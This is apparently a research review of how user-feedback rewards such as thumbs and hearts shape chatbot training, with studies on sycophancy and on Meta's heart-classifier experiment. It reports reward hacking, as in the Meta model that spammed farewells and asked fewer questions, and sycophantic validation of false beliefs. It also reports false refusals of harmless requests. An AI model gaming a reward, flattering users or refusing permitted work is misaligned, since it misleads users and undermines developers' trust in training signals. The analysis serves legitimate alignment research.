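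Jiang and colleagues work at Alibaba and were promoting a rival method, just as the NVIDIA team was promoting GDPO. Their mathematics results are still striking, because GDPO left both models worse than before training while producing almost no overlong answers. When they kept separate normalisation but removed GDPO's final rescaling across the batch, the smaller model reached 38.8%, almost the same as with summed rewards, so separate normalisation can't fully explain the poor results.

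Separate normalisation stops a term from dominating through its scale, but it also gives every term equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues show that with K unrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. For two rewards that is 71%, which is higher than the 45% in the noisy example but lower than the 100% that the primary had alone. For five it is 45%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) includes training logs from a failed GDPO run with five rewards, where the diagnosis was dilution of the correctness signal. None of the four GDPO variants in the logs beat the existing method, though the logs give too little detail to rule out other causes.

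Normalising each reward separately also causes problems when a reward barely distinguishes between the responses in a group. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread amplifies noise in the updates. Suppose a classifier gives four responses chances of a heart that differ only in the third decimal place. Normalisation stretches these trivial differences until they count as much as a real difference in the primary reward. A developer can still give the user term a small weight after normalisation, but that brings back the problem of choosing the weight.

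### Competing for a limited amount of change

A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the base policy, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move. Some developers instead stop training after a fixed number of steps, or once the policy has moved a fixed distance. Under either limit, even an unrelated reward can reduce how much the policy improves on the primary reward.

Suppose the user term in the running example ignores flattery and gives one point for an emoji. The base policy uses emoji in 20% of both its candid and its flattering answers. Under the fixed penalty, with both weights at 1, flattery still falls to 3.3%, and the policy moves further from the base to add emoji. But suppose the developer caps the KL divergence from the base at about 0.12, the amount reached with the primary reward alone. Adding emoji then uses up much of that limit, so flattery falls only to 9.4%.

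In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyze a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy at KL distance K can improve average quality by at most σ·√(2K), so doubling the gain takes at least four times the distance. The proof covers only one reward, but the same geometry suggests that if two rewards are independent, equally weighted and equally spread, the best split of a fixed distance gives each about 71% of the gain it could have had alone.

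Rewards can also compete for a fixed number of training steps, and the model may improve the easier one first. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for short and correct mathematical answers, it reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 of 500 steps, while its correctness reward fell. The correctness reward later recovered under GDPO, but a developer who had stopped training early would have been left with a less accurate model.

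In a larger model, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Praise may likewise be easier to learn than good judgement, since a model can add it to almost any answer. If so, modestly reducing the weight on user ratings might do little to restore the primary reward signal. This inference needs a direct test, because a length limit is a very different kind of reward.

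Fixed weights can also keep directing training effort towards an aim that the model has nearly achieved. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced each reward's weight as its average approached the maximum. This improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, which suggests that easy rewards had been taking effort away from correctness, although each setup was trained only once.

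### Predicting which behaviours will grow

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for which behaviours training will amplify. Let g(x, y) measure any behaviour, for example 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the ideal policy,

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(β·R)) / Z

The covariance is over the base policy's responses to the same prompt, and Z is their average value of e^(β·R). Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to have larger values of e^(β·R). In the running example with a user weight of 0.5, e^(β·R) is 2.72 for the flattering answer and 7.39 for the candid one. By the theorem, flattery falls by 11.6 percentage points, from 20% to 8.4%, as before.

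When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately β·Cov(g, R). Their theorem treats the reward as a single score, but the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the approximation extends naturally to several terms:

change in g ≈ β · Σ wᵢ·Cov(g, rᵢ)

A primary reward that favours candour reduces sycophancy, and a user-rating term that favours flattery increases it. Sycophancy rises above its base level once the total increase is larger than the total reduction, even if the primary reward's contribution has not changed.

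The effect also depends on the base policy. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the base policy shows it. The reward therefore has little effect on a model that almost never flatters. If the base rate in the example were 1% instead of 20%, a user weight of 1.5 would raise flattery to only 2.7%. The same user term could be fairly harmless in one model and damaging in another that already tends to flatter.

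When optimisation is strong, average scores are a less reliable guide to which behaviour will increase. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while corrections score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 10. Agreement has the higher average, so weak optimisation increases it. Strong optimisation favours the rare correction that scores 10, so corrections increase instead. Strong optimisation could equally favour a few unusually charming pieces of flattery.

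Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 128 responses to each. They told the model to agree in half of the responses and to correct the user in the other half, then scored them all with three public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

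The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicted behaviour. They had a separate model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts whose rewards tilted towards agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The exact percentage should be treated with caution because the instructions to agree or correct may also have changed the tone of the responses, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Their reward models learned from people's comparisons of responses, not from live thumbs ratings, so the result is more relevant to a typical primary reward than to a user term. It suggests that a primary reward can limit sycophancy on average and still encourage it on many individual prompts, where a user term that favours agreement would encourage it further. Shapira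 and colleagues also conjecture that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, as happens in a live product, but they did not test this. They also derive a penalty on agreement that could be used in training to correct the tilt.

### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Both reward terms are imperfect measures of what the developer wants, although the example so far has treated the primary reward as accurate. Optimising too much for an imperfect reward can make responses worse, as it did with OpenAI's summaries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell. Its score from the smaller reward model used in training kept rising. According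 to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train directly on preferences show the same pattern. Training on thumbs labels without a reward model therefore may not avoid the problem.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a language model for creative writing against an AI judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. The model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose to 803 under a larger reference judge, then fell to 501 by the end of training. Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on fixed test pairs, but training against them produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. The reference judge was a model trained on Reddit votes, so human readers may not agree that the writing got worse.

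The finding is still relevant to user-feedback terms. Meta's heart classifier did well on logged conversations, but that is little evidence of how it would score the unusual responses a model might produce when trained to raise the classifier's score.

Aouad and colleagues find that collecting more ratings helps only slowly. In their model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern closely. The model also assumes that labels are noisy but not biased. If users consistently prefer flattery to candour, the reward model will learn that preference more accurately as ratings accumulate.

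### Which route applied in April 2025

OpenAI has not disclosed which of these routes weakened its primary reward. In its post of 2 May, the company says that the choice of rewards and "their relative weighting" shape a model's behaviour, but it doesn't say how it scales the scores, how it decides when to stop training, or which algorithm it uses.

Taken literally, OpenAI's phrase about a weakened "influence" best fits dilution, because under pure opposition the primary reward pushes the model as strongly as before. The April model's good test results in mathematics and coding are slight evidence for opposition, because dilution should weaken everything the primary reward supports, while opposition should do damage mainly where users' ratings disagree with it. But separate rewards for correct answers may have protected those two abilities, and several mechanisms may have operated at once.

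## What do users' ratings favour, and which safety aims do they work against?

A user-feedback term works against the primary reward only when users like responses that the primary reward scores low. When the two agree, the main risk is that the term dilutes the primary reward. The harm it can do therefore depends on what users approve of and how accurately their ratings record it.

### What a click records

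A thumbs-up shows that one user was pleased enough at that moment to click, but not why. Han and colleagues read Meta AI responses that had received hearts and found that these typically had an encouraging tone, ended the conversation on a good note, or gave factual answers that users took to be correct. Few users can check a fact before they click, so an answer that only sounds right can also receive a heart. The team's classifier was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

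Han and colleagues also compared new users' reactions on their first day on Meta AI with whether they were still active in their second week. After the team controlled for other first-day activity, a rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. A higher thumbs-down rate went with 7% lower odds. In a small study at Meta, Nie and colleagues found that predicted thumbs-up correlated strongly with their main reward model, which they had trained on annotators' preferences. Users and annotators seem to agree about many ordinary differences in quality. But the retention figures can't distinguish users who were helped from those who were merely flattered.

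### Four biases in thumbs ratings

Nie and colleagues found four biases that made thumbs predictions easy to exploit, and cited them as a reason to keep these predictions out of the reinforcement-learning reward. They did not publish the size of each bias, so the numbers in the examples below are hypothetical.

People often leave a clarifying question unrated and give their thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. Suppose 1,000 users ask which laptop to buy, and the chatbot first asks about their budget. Five give that question a thumbs-up, and 40 give one to the recommendation after it. Another 1,000 users get a long generic answer straight away, and 20 give it a thumbs-up. Asking first earns more than twice as many thumbs-up in total, 45 against 20. But a reward model that scores one message at a time learns that the question earns a thumbs-up 0.5% of the time and the generic answer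 2%, so it will favour long answers over questions, as Nie and colleagues observed.

Users also tend to leave ratings at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. Suppose there are 100 conversations, each with nine useful replies and a farewell, and ten users leave a thumbs-up, eight of them on the farewell. Then 8% of farewells get a thumbs-up, compared with about 0.2% of useful replies, even though the useful replies are what pleased the users. If a student says halfway through a revision session that they are getting tired, a reply that praises their effort and wishes them good night will score higher than one that suggests a short break and another problem. Meta's hearts show the same tendency on a smaller scale. In Han and colleagues' training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

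Nie and colleagues write that this ending bias reproduces the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. The resemblance is only partial, because wishing someone good night doesn't endorse a false belief, and OpenAI did not trace that sycophancy to the ends of conversations.

A different bias comes from the kind of conversation. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings from the use alone, regardless of how good the response is. Suppose 95% of ratings on romantic role-play and 70% of those on image requests are positive, with equal numbers of ratings from each. A model given only the use will rank a random thumbs-up above a random thumbs-down about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. This casts some doubt on the heart classifier's success rate of about 85%, because its test compared responses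 from different conversations. Hearts cluster in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so part of that accuracy may come from recognising the subject.

Users also carry their mood from one message to the next. Someone who is delighted with a draft cover letter might ask about the application deadline, get the wrong date and still press thumbs-up. If cheerful users give a thumbs-up to 6% of their next replies, right or wrong, and other users to 1%, a reward model can predict the ratings quite well from the user's earlier messages. It will then give the right date and the wrong date nearly the same score.

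Delayed ratings and friendly endings change which of several responses to the same prompt scores highest, so they directly change what the model learns to write. The subject and the user's earlier mood are usually the same for every candidate response, so a reward model that relied on them alone would score all the candidates alike, and reinforcement learning would get nothing useful from it. They can still distort other kinds of training. A developer who fine-tunes only on responses above a fixed score will include too many from well-liked uses, and a method that trains directly on thumbs labels, such as KTO, will treat the wrong deadline as a desirable answer. A response can also change the subject, for example by turning a friendly chat romantic, and get the higher score that goes with romance.

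### Who rates and who stays silent

Because so few messages get a heart, a small group of users who rate often could determine most of the reward. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users prefer a candid answer and 100 prefer a flattering one. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second leave a rating, the developer receives 9 votes for candour and 20 for flattery. Adding more users with the same habits would not change the ratio. Nobody has shown that users who prefer flattery rate more often than others, but hearts cluster in emotional conversations, which makes it a reasonable worry.

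Ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, show how much the mix of rated interactions can shift within a year. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 563,612 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive, and the monthly figure rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025. Over the same period, the share of rated interactions about software development fell, while the share about subjects such as mental health and personal relationships grew. Signs that the user was distressed or otherwise vulnerable also became more common.

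The researchers offer several explanations. Better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people may give a thumbs-down for broken code, and personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The data can't show which of these happened. If a developer retrains on the ratings, any of these changes would alter what the model is rewarded for, even if no individual user's taste had changed.

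Sharma and colleagues warn that users who leave ratings choose to do so and may differ systematically from other users. They suspect that very good and very bad experiences are both over-represented. A developer can see the subjects of unrated conversations, so it can reweight the data to correct for which subjects get rated most, but it doesn't know how users who left no rating would have rated theirs.

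### Correcting false beliefs

Much of the early evidence that human feedback rewards agreement came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which Mrinank Sharma led before the Claude study. It found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, it also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

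But agreement is often the right response, and a preference for it is harmful only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two cases. They used an AI grader that judged whether the user's claim was valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, then scored each response from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On two sets of test examples, the grader matched people's judgements about 92% and 93% of the time.

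The researchers applied it to three public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers imagined they had written the request and chose the more helpful response. Chatbot Arena is an open website where the public votes between two models' answers. Community Alignment, which aims to capture diverse values, had annotators in five countries choose among four responses. For each dataset, the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

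| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The overall preference for agreement was small, and much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred responses that challenged the user when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid.

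The results are less reassuring about live ratings. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a live product, because its voters are ordinary users who choose what they personally like. Their preference for agreement was strongest in the last row, where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. It also grew from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The preference for validation was also stronger in conversations with people who seemed closed to disagreement, who may be the ones who most need to hear it. Still, voters on a website for comparing models differ from people seeking help, and they see two answers side by side, which may make a poor one easier to spot.

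A small preference can also become a large change in behaviour. When two Chatbot Arena responses differed in agreeableness, voters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score the agreeable response 0.36 points higher. Training would then double the odds of that response with λ at 0.5, and multiply them by about 37 with λ at 0.1, under the reweighting rule for an ideal policy. This calculation assumes voters were rewarding agreement itself. They were probably often rewarding a correct answer that happened to agree with them, so the real effect on sycophancy should be smaller.

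An AI judge's grading instructions can also increase sycophancy. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against AI judges whose instructions stressed either a value, such as supportiveness or empathy, or its opposite. The model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests when the instructions stressed the value and 36.9% when they stressed the opposite. The team had picked 20 values likely to show such an effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results. But a developer whose primary reward comes from an AI judge could introduce some sycophancy this way without using user ratings.

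Personal information had a larger effect and required no further training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The memory changes in OpenAI's April 2025 update could therefore have made ChatGPT more agreeable even without the ratings. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were written to invite sycophancy, so the figures don't measure the effect in everyday use.

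Excessive agreement can change what users do after the conversation. In a study of real interpersonal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the relationship (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). A thumbs-up from one person in a conflict leaves out the other, who may bear much of the harm.

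### Protecting users' judgement

A chatbot can also take over too much of a person's thinking without stating anything false. Anthropic's study of Claude, by Sharma and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence about how users rate such conversations. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, they mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects.

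They looked for three forms of it. Reality distortion potential arises when the chatbot validates a questionable belief, for example by telling a user that ordinary coincidences prove a conspiracy against them. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let the chatbot decide who is good or bad, for example when it calls a partner "toxic" and the user accepts that. Action distortion potential arises when users let the chatbot make personal decisions for them, for example by asking what to text someone they are dating and sending the reply word for word.

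Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with no apparent relevance, such as routine coding. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each form in the remaining conversations as absent, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard for a four-level scale, especially since the analysis of thumbs ratings depends on distinguishing mild from moderate.

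The team ran this process on 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe form, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. At least moderate potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

The ratings came from the separate set of 563,612 interactions. For all three forms, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a thumbs-up rate above the 79.8% average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so users being more generous when they discuss personal matters can't fully explain it.

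The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. The thumbs-up rate was again above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. Some of these users thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. The rate was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs.

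This difference is partly due to the method. The main sign that someone has acted against their values is that they express regret, such as by saying "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude drafted, and a person who regrets taking advice is unlikely to praise it. A person who has adopted a false belief has no such reason to complain. Thumbs ratings can therefore catch harm that users notice before they click, but not harm they notice a week later or never notice. A reward model trained on the ratings would learn to penalise the harm users notice in time, and might learn to reward the rest.

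The finding has some weaknesses. The researchers classified everything that came before the rated message, so the user may have been rating something other than the worrying part. They also couldn't know how the same user would have rated a more careful response. The classifier may also have biased the comparison. Its screening instructions treat correcting the chatbot or pushing back as a sign of healthy use, and a long absence of pushback as a warning sign. Users who push back are probably also more likely to give a thumbs-down, so some of the extra approval may come from selecting compliant users, though the study doesn't show how much.

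The monthly data also support this, but only weakly. In mental health conversations, for instance, disempowerment potential was more common in months when the subject was more popular, with a correlation of 0.92. But two quantities that both rise over a year will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other, and Sharma and colleagues say they cannot rule out other causes.

The team then tested whether a more conventional reward, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, would discourage this behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering reply, and the team kept the 360 most likely to draw one out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and the preference model picked the best response from samples of increasing size. For comparison, the team also selected responses using two artificial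 scorers, one that always avoided disempowering responses and one that always chose them.

Selecting more strongly with the ordinary preference model barely changed how often the chosen response was disempowering. The model didn't encourage disempowering responses as strongly as the raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. If a developer's primary reward behaved the same way, it would do little to counteract a user-feedback term that favoured these responses even slightly.

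The test prompts were artificial, however, and the grader was noisy. It sometimes treated two responses with the same advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "you know best". In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten all day has a report to finish and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both responses tell the user to eat first. The preference model gave 0.84 to the one that only gave instructions and −0.14 to the one that left the decision to the user. Many people would find the direct answer kinder and more useful. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and not just a lapse that users would later regret.

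### Appropriate refusals

A refusal almost always disappoints the person who made the request, even when it is justified. Han and colleagues found that their heart classifier sometimes penalised valid refusals for this reason. They tried using a lightweight safety classifier to filter out training examples that seemed to teach this bias, but that reduced it only marginally. In the end they did no major filtering, kept the adversarial conversations in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

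The team didn't explain why filtering helped so little. One possible reason is that a filter can remove harmful answers that received hearts but can't add hearts to refusals. Suppose ordinary replies receive a heart once in a thousand messages and refusals never do. Even after the developer deletes every harmful answer, refusals will still receive hearts less often than any other kind of response, and the classifier will still give them lower scores. Deleting the refusals as well would leave the classifier with no reliable basis for scoring them.

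Users' dislike of refusals is sometimes useful. In an early version of Meta's character chatbots, more than 20% of replies to a sample of real traffic were false refusals, in which the model declined a harmless request. A reward that discouraged these would have improved the product. But a missing heart looks the same whether the chatbot refused to write a love poem or refused to help someone stalk a former partner. Nie and colleagues instead had annotators mark whether a response was a false refusal. An annotator following guidelines can also consider the former partner's interests, which the user has reason to ignore.

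Han and colleagues found that, in general, their heart reward was negatively correlated with their safety reward and positively correlated with their helpfulness reward. Of the aims in this section, refusing harmful requests therefore has the clearest evidence of direct opposition between a user-feedback term and another reward. Refusal is also relatively easy to monitor, because a developer can keep a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many the model answers. The later section on Meta's training runs describes what happened to safety when the team put weight on hearts.

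### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues use the term "author-coupled labelling" for cases where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, as in a live product. They conjecture that this produces more sycophantic feedback than independent annotators would give.

Shapira and colleagues base their argument on two reasons a rater might prefer an agreeable answer to a true one. The first is that the agreeable answer seems kinder or saves the user from embarrassment, which could sway an independent annotator as easily as the user. The second, which they call self-agreement, is that the rater shares the user's mistaken belief and so thinks the agreeable answer is correct. Self-agreement should be much stronger when the rater is the user who expressed the belief.

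Suppose 20% of the public holds a misconception. People who hold it prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 70% of the time, and everyone else prefers the agreeing answer 30% of the time. If users who hold the misconception rate the answers to their own questions, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons. If the developer shows the same answers to randomly chosen annotators, it wins only 38%, because most of them don't hold the misconception. A reward model trained on the users' ratings would therefore score the agreeing answer higher, while one trained on the annotators' ratings would score the correction higher.

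Winning most comparisons isn't always enough to tilt the reward, though. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward for agreement exceeds the average reward for correction exactly when the following quantity is positive:

B(x) = average of log [ P(agreeing preferred) / P(correcting preferred) ]

B averages the log-odds that agreement wins, over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response to the prompt x, so a few heavy losses for agreement can outweigh many narrow wins. If agreement wins 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time on the tenth, it wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is about −0.09 and the reward slightly favours correction. Even author-coupled ratings might therefore favour honesty on average if users strongly rejected the worst flattery.

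Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly. The preference for agreement on invalid moral claims is stronger in the Chatbot Arena data, but this may have other causes, because the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared also differ in their participants, subjects and instructions. In a proper test, the people who wrote a set of prompts and a group of strangers would judge the same pairs of responses, and researchers would then compare B for the two groups.

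The result would help show how much protection a primary reward can offer. If self-agreement causes most of the bias, independent annotators provide a check on users' ratings, and developers have good reason to give the annotators' judgements much more weight. If kindness towards the user causes most of it, annotators will share the bias, and a primary reward based on their choices will already contain it.

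## What happened when Meta trained deployed chatbots on user reactions?

OpenAI published no measurements of how its thumbs reward affected GPT-4o. The closest public evidence comes from Meta's experiment with the heart classifier described earlier. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot, each with a different weight on predicted hearts, and tested all three on live users.

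### Three models, one changed weight

Meta AI's users could also leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but hearts were more strongly linked to retention. The team combined the heart classifier with its reward models for helpfulness and safety, and gave each of the three its own set of prompts.

Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

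| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score is the average score the helpfulness reward model gave on a fixed set of prompts. The two safety measures come from separate test sets.

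### The gain in hearts

Each arm of the A/B test covered a million prompts. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate model 1,097 and the aggressive model 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over the baseline is 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate model and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive model.

These intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as an independent trial, but one person sends many prompts, and someone who likes leaving hearts will leave several. If this clustering raised the variance by 17%, the moderate model's gain would no longer be statistically significant. The aggressive model's gain would stay significant even if the variance rose almost ninefold, so training hard on predicted hearts almost certainly produced more hearts. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts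 were already most common.

In absolute terms, the aggressive model earned only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, an increase of 0.028 percentage points. Retention was part of the case for using hearts, since among new users a heart rate ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying. But even if hearts caused people to stay, and the relationship held at this scale, the aggressive model's increase would raise those odds by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues left training for retention to future work and suspected that some of the new behaviour pleased users briefly at the expense of longer-term engagement.

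### Helpfulness fell although its weight stayed the same

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because adding a constant to every reward score would change them without changing any ranking. The differences in score are more informative. If the helpfulness model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the moderate model's gap of 0.07 points gives a typical baseline response about a 52% chance of being preferred to a typical moderate one, and the aggressive model's gap of 0.25 points raises that chance to about 56%. The loss is modest, but it occurred in the reward with the largest weight.

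That weight stayed at 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 64% and then to 54%. Han and colleagues consider such a trade-off unavoidable when the amount of optimisation is fixed, which matches the competition for a limited amount of change described earlier.

The two rewards were positively correlated, so direct opposition between them is a less obvious explanation. Under the covariance rule of Shapira and colleagues, adding a reward that correlates with helpfulness should make responses more helpful. But the rule compares responses to the same prompt, and the correlation may have come largely from differences between conversations. The correlation may also not hold at extreme scores. A warm and useful answer can score well on both rewards, but many of the classifier's highest scores went to farewells, which may contain no help.

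A control run could separate the two explanations. The team could replace the heart classifier with a reward of equal weight and spread that is unrelated to helpfulness, such as one for a punctuation style. If helpfulness fell just as far, competition would be enough to explain the loss. If it fell less, the heart reward itself probably conflicted with helpfulness.

The results also show no sign that a small enough heart weight could be added without reducing helpfulness. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 lowered helpfulness by 0.07 points, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered it by another 0.18. The drop per unit of weight was slightly larger in the second step, but with only two trained models to compare, that difference could easily be noise.

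The safety results are harder to interpret. Violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate model, but tripling the heart weight did not increase them further, which is surprising if rewarding hearts directly discourages refusals. The rise could easily be due to chance if the test set had 1,000 prompts, but probably not if it had 10,000. Han and colleagues judge that their combination of rewards largely maintained both safety and helpfulness. That is a fair description of the safety figures, but a generous one of the aggressive model's helpfulness.

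### A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye

The most visible change was a habit of ending conversations, which earned reward because users tend to leave hearts on farewells. The aggressive model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" In one example, a user repeatedly typed gibberish, and the model answered each message with another goodbye and good wishes. Han and colleagues found that this happened most often when a prompt was unclear or contained no real request.

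Han and colleagues list reward hacking as visible in the aggressive model but not in the moderate one, though the moderate weight reduced the problem without removing it. The moderate model didn't repeat itself in the same way, but its use of "bye" nearly tripled, and both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of the paper's sample responses, the moderate model answers a simple greeting by saying that it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day, which Han and colleagues themselves describe as "reward-hacky".

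The missing questions may matter more than the goodbyes. In another sample, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline offers sympathy and asks what is on their mind. The response with the higher heart score offers similar sympathy, reassures the user that hard times pass and introduces a list of resources, but doesn't end with a question. The list could help someone in serious trouble, but the response offers it without first finding out what is wrong. The classifier gives little credit to a message whose value depends on what comes next, as with the clarifying questions that users leave unrated.

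The increase in messages containing "bye" also accounts for very little of the gain in hearts. In the training data, these messages were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. If that still held, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%, compared with the observed 28%. The rest must have come from other changes, including a more cheerful tone and more exclamation marks. Filtering out every "bye" would therefore make the hacking harder to notice but leave most of its effect in place.

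Some familiar shortcuts did not appear. Response length, for example, changed by 2% or less, probably because the team had checked beforehand that the classifier's scores had little correlation with length. Developers can run such a check only for shortcuts they already suspect. Han and colleagues found the change in tone by running a sentiment classifier and reading examples, and they warn that these methods scale poorly and can miss finer changes. Unexpected shortcuts are a bigger problem with user feedback than with most rewards because users, not researchers, determine which responses score well.

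The experiment shows that a user-feedback term with a fixed weight can lower a primary reward, as OpenAI believed had happened with GPT-4o. Their metrics don't include a test of sycophancy, so the experiment can't show whether training on hearts made Meta AI more likely to endorse false beliefs. A chatbot can be cheerful and honest, but the classifier was poor at recognising factual answers, which gives some reason for concern.

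### What a correlation of 0.95 validates

Han and colleagues tested whether the classifier's scores predict what real users do. They had the classifier score ten earlier candidate models' responses to the same 10,000 user prompts, then compared each model's average score with the change in hearts it had produced in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship was clearly strong despite the small sample of ten models.

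The new models give some evidence that the classifier's predictions held up under training. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate model and 33% for the aggressive one, while the live gains were 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, but each was within the confidence interval for the live result.

However, both sides of this comparison measure hearts, so it shows that the classifier can predict hearts but not whether users benefited. Suppose each new version of a chatbot praises users' business plans a little more than the last, and hearts rise each time. A good classifier will predict every rise, and the correlation will be close to 1, even if the users then lose more money. In a milder example from the Meta AI experiment, the aggressive model had the highest predicted score and the most hearts, but it was the least helpful of the three by Meta's own measure.

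To test for benefit, a developer would have to compare the predictions with something other than the same click, such as the accuracy of the answers or users' own judgement a week later. OpenAI's A/B tests of the April update had a similar weakness.

### The failed twelfth version of Meta's character chatbots

Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the primary reward for Meta's character chatbots. The annotators mainly judged how engaging a response was, so their preferences were a limited safeguard against training the chatbots to please users. Even before the public launch, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% to 56% across seven versions.

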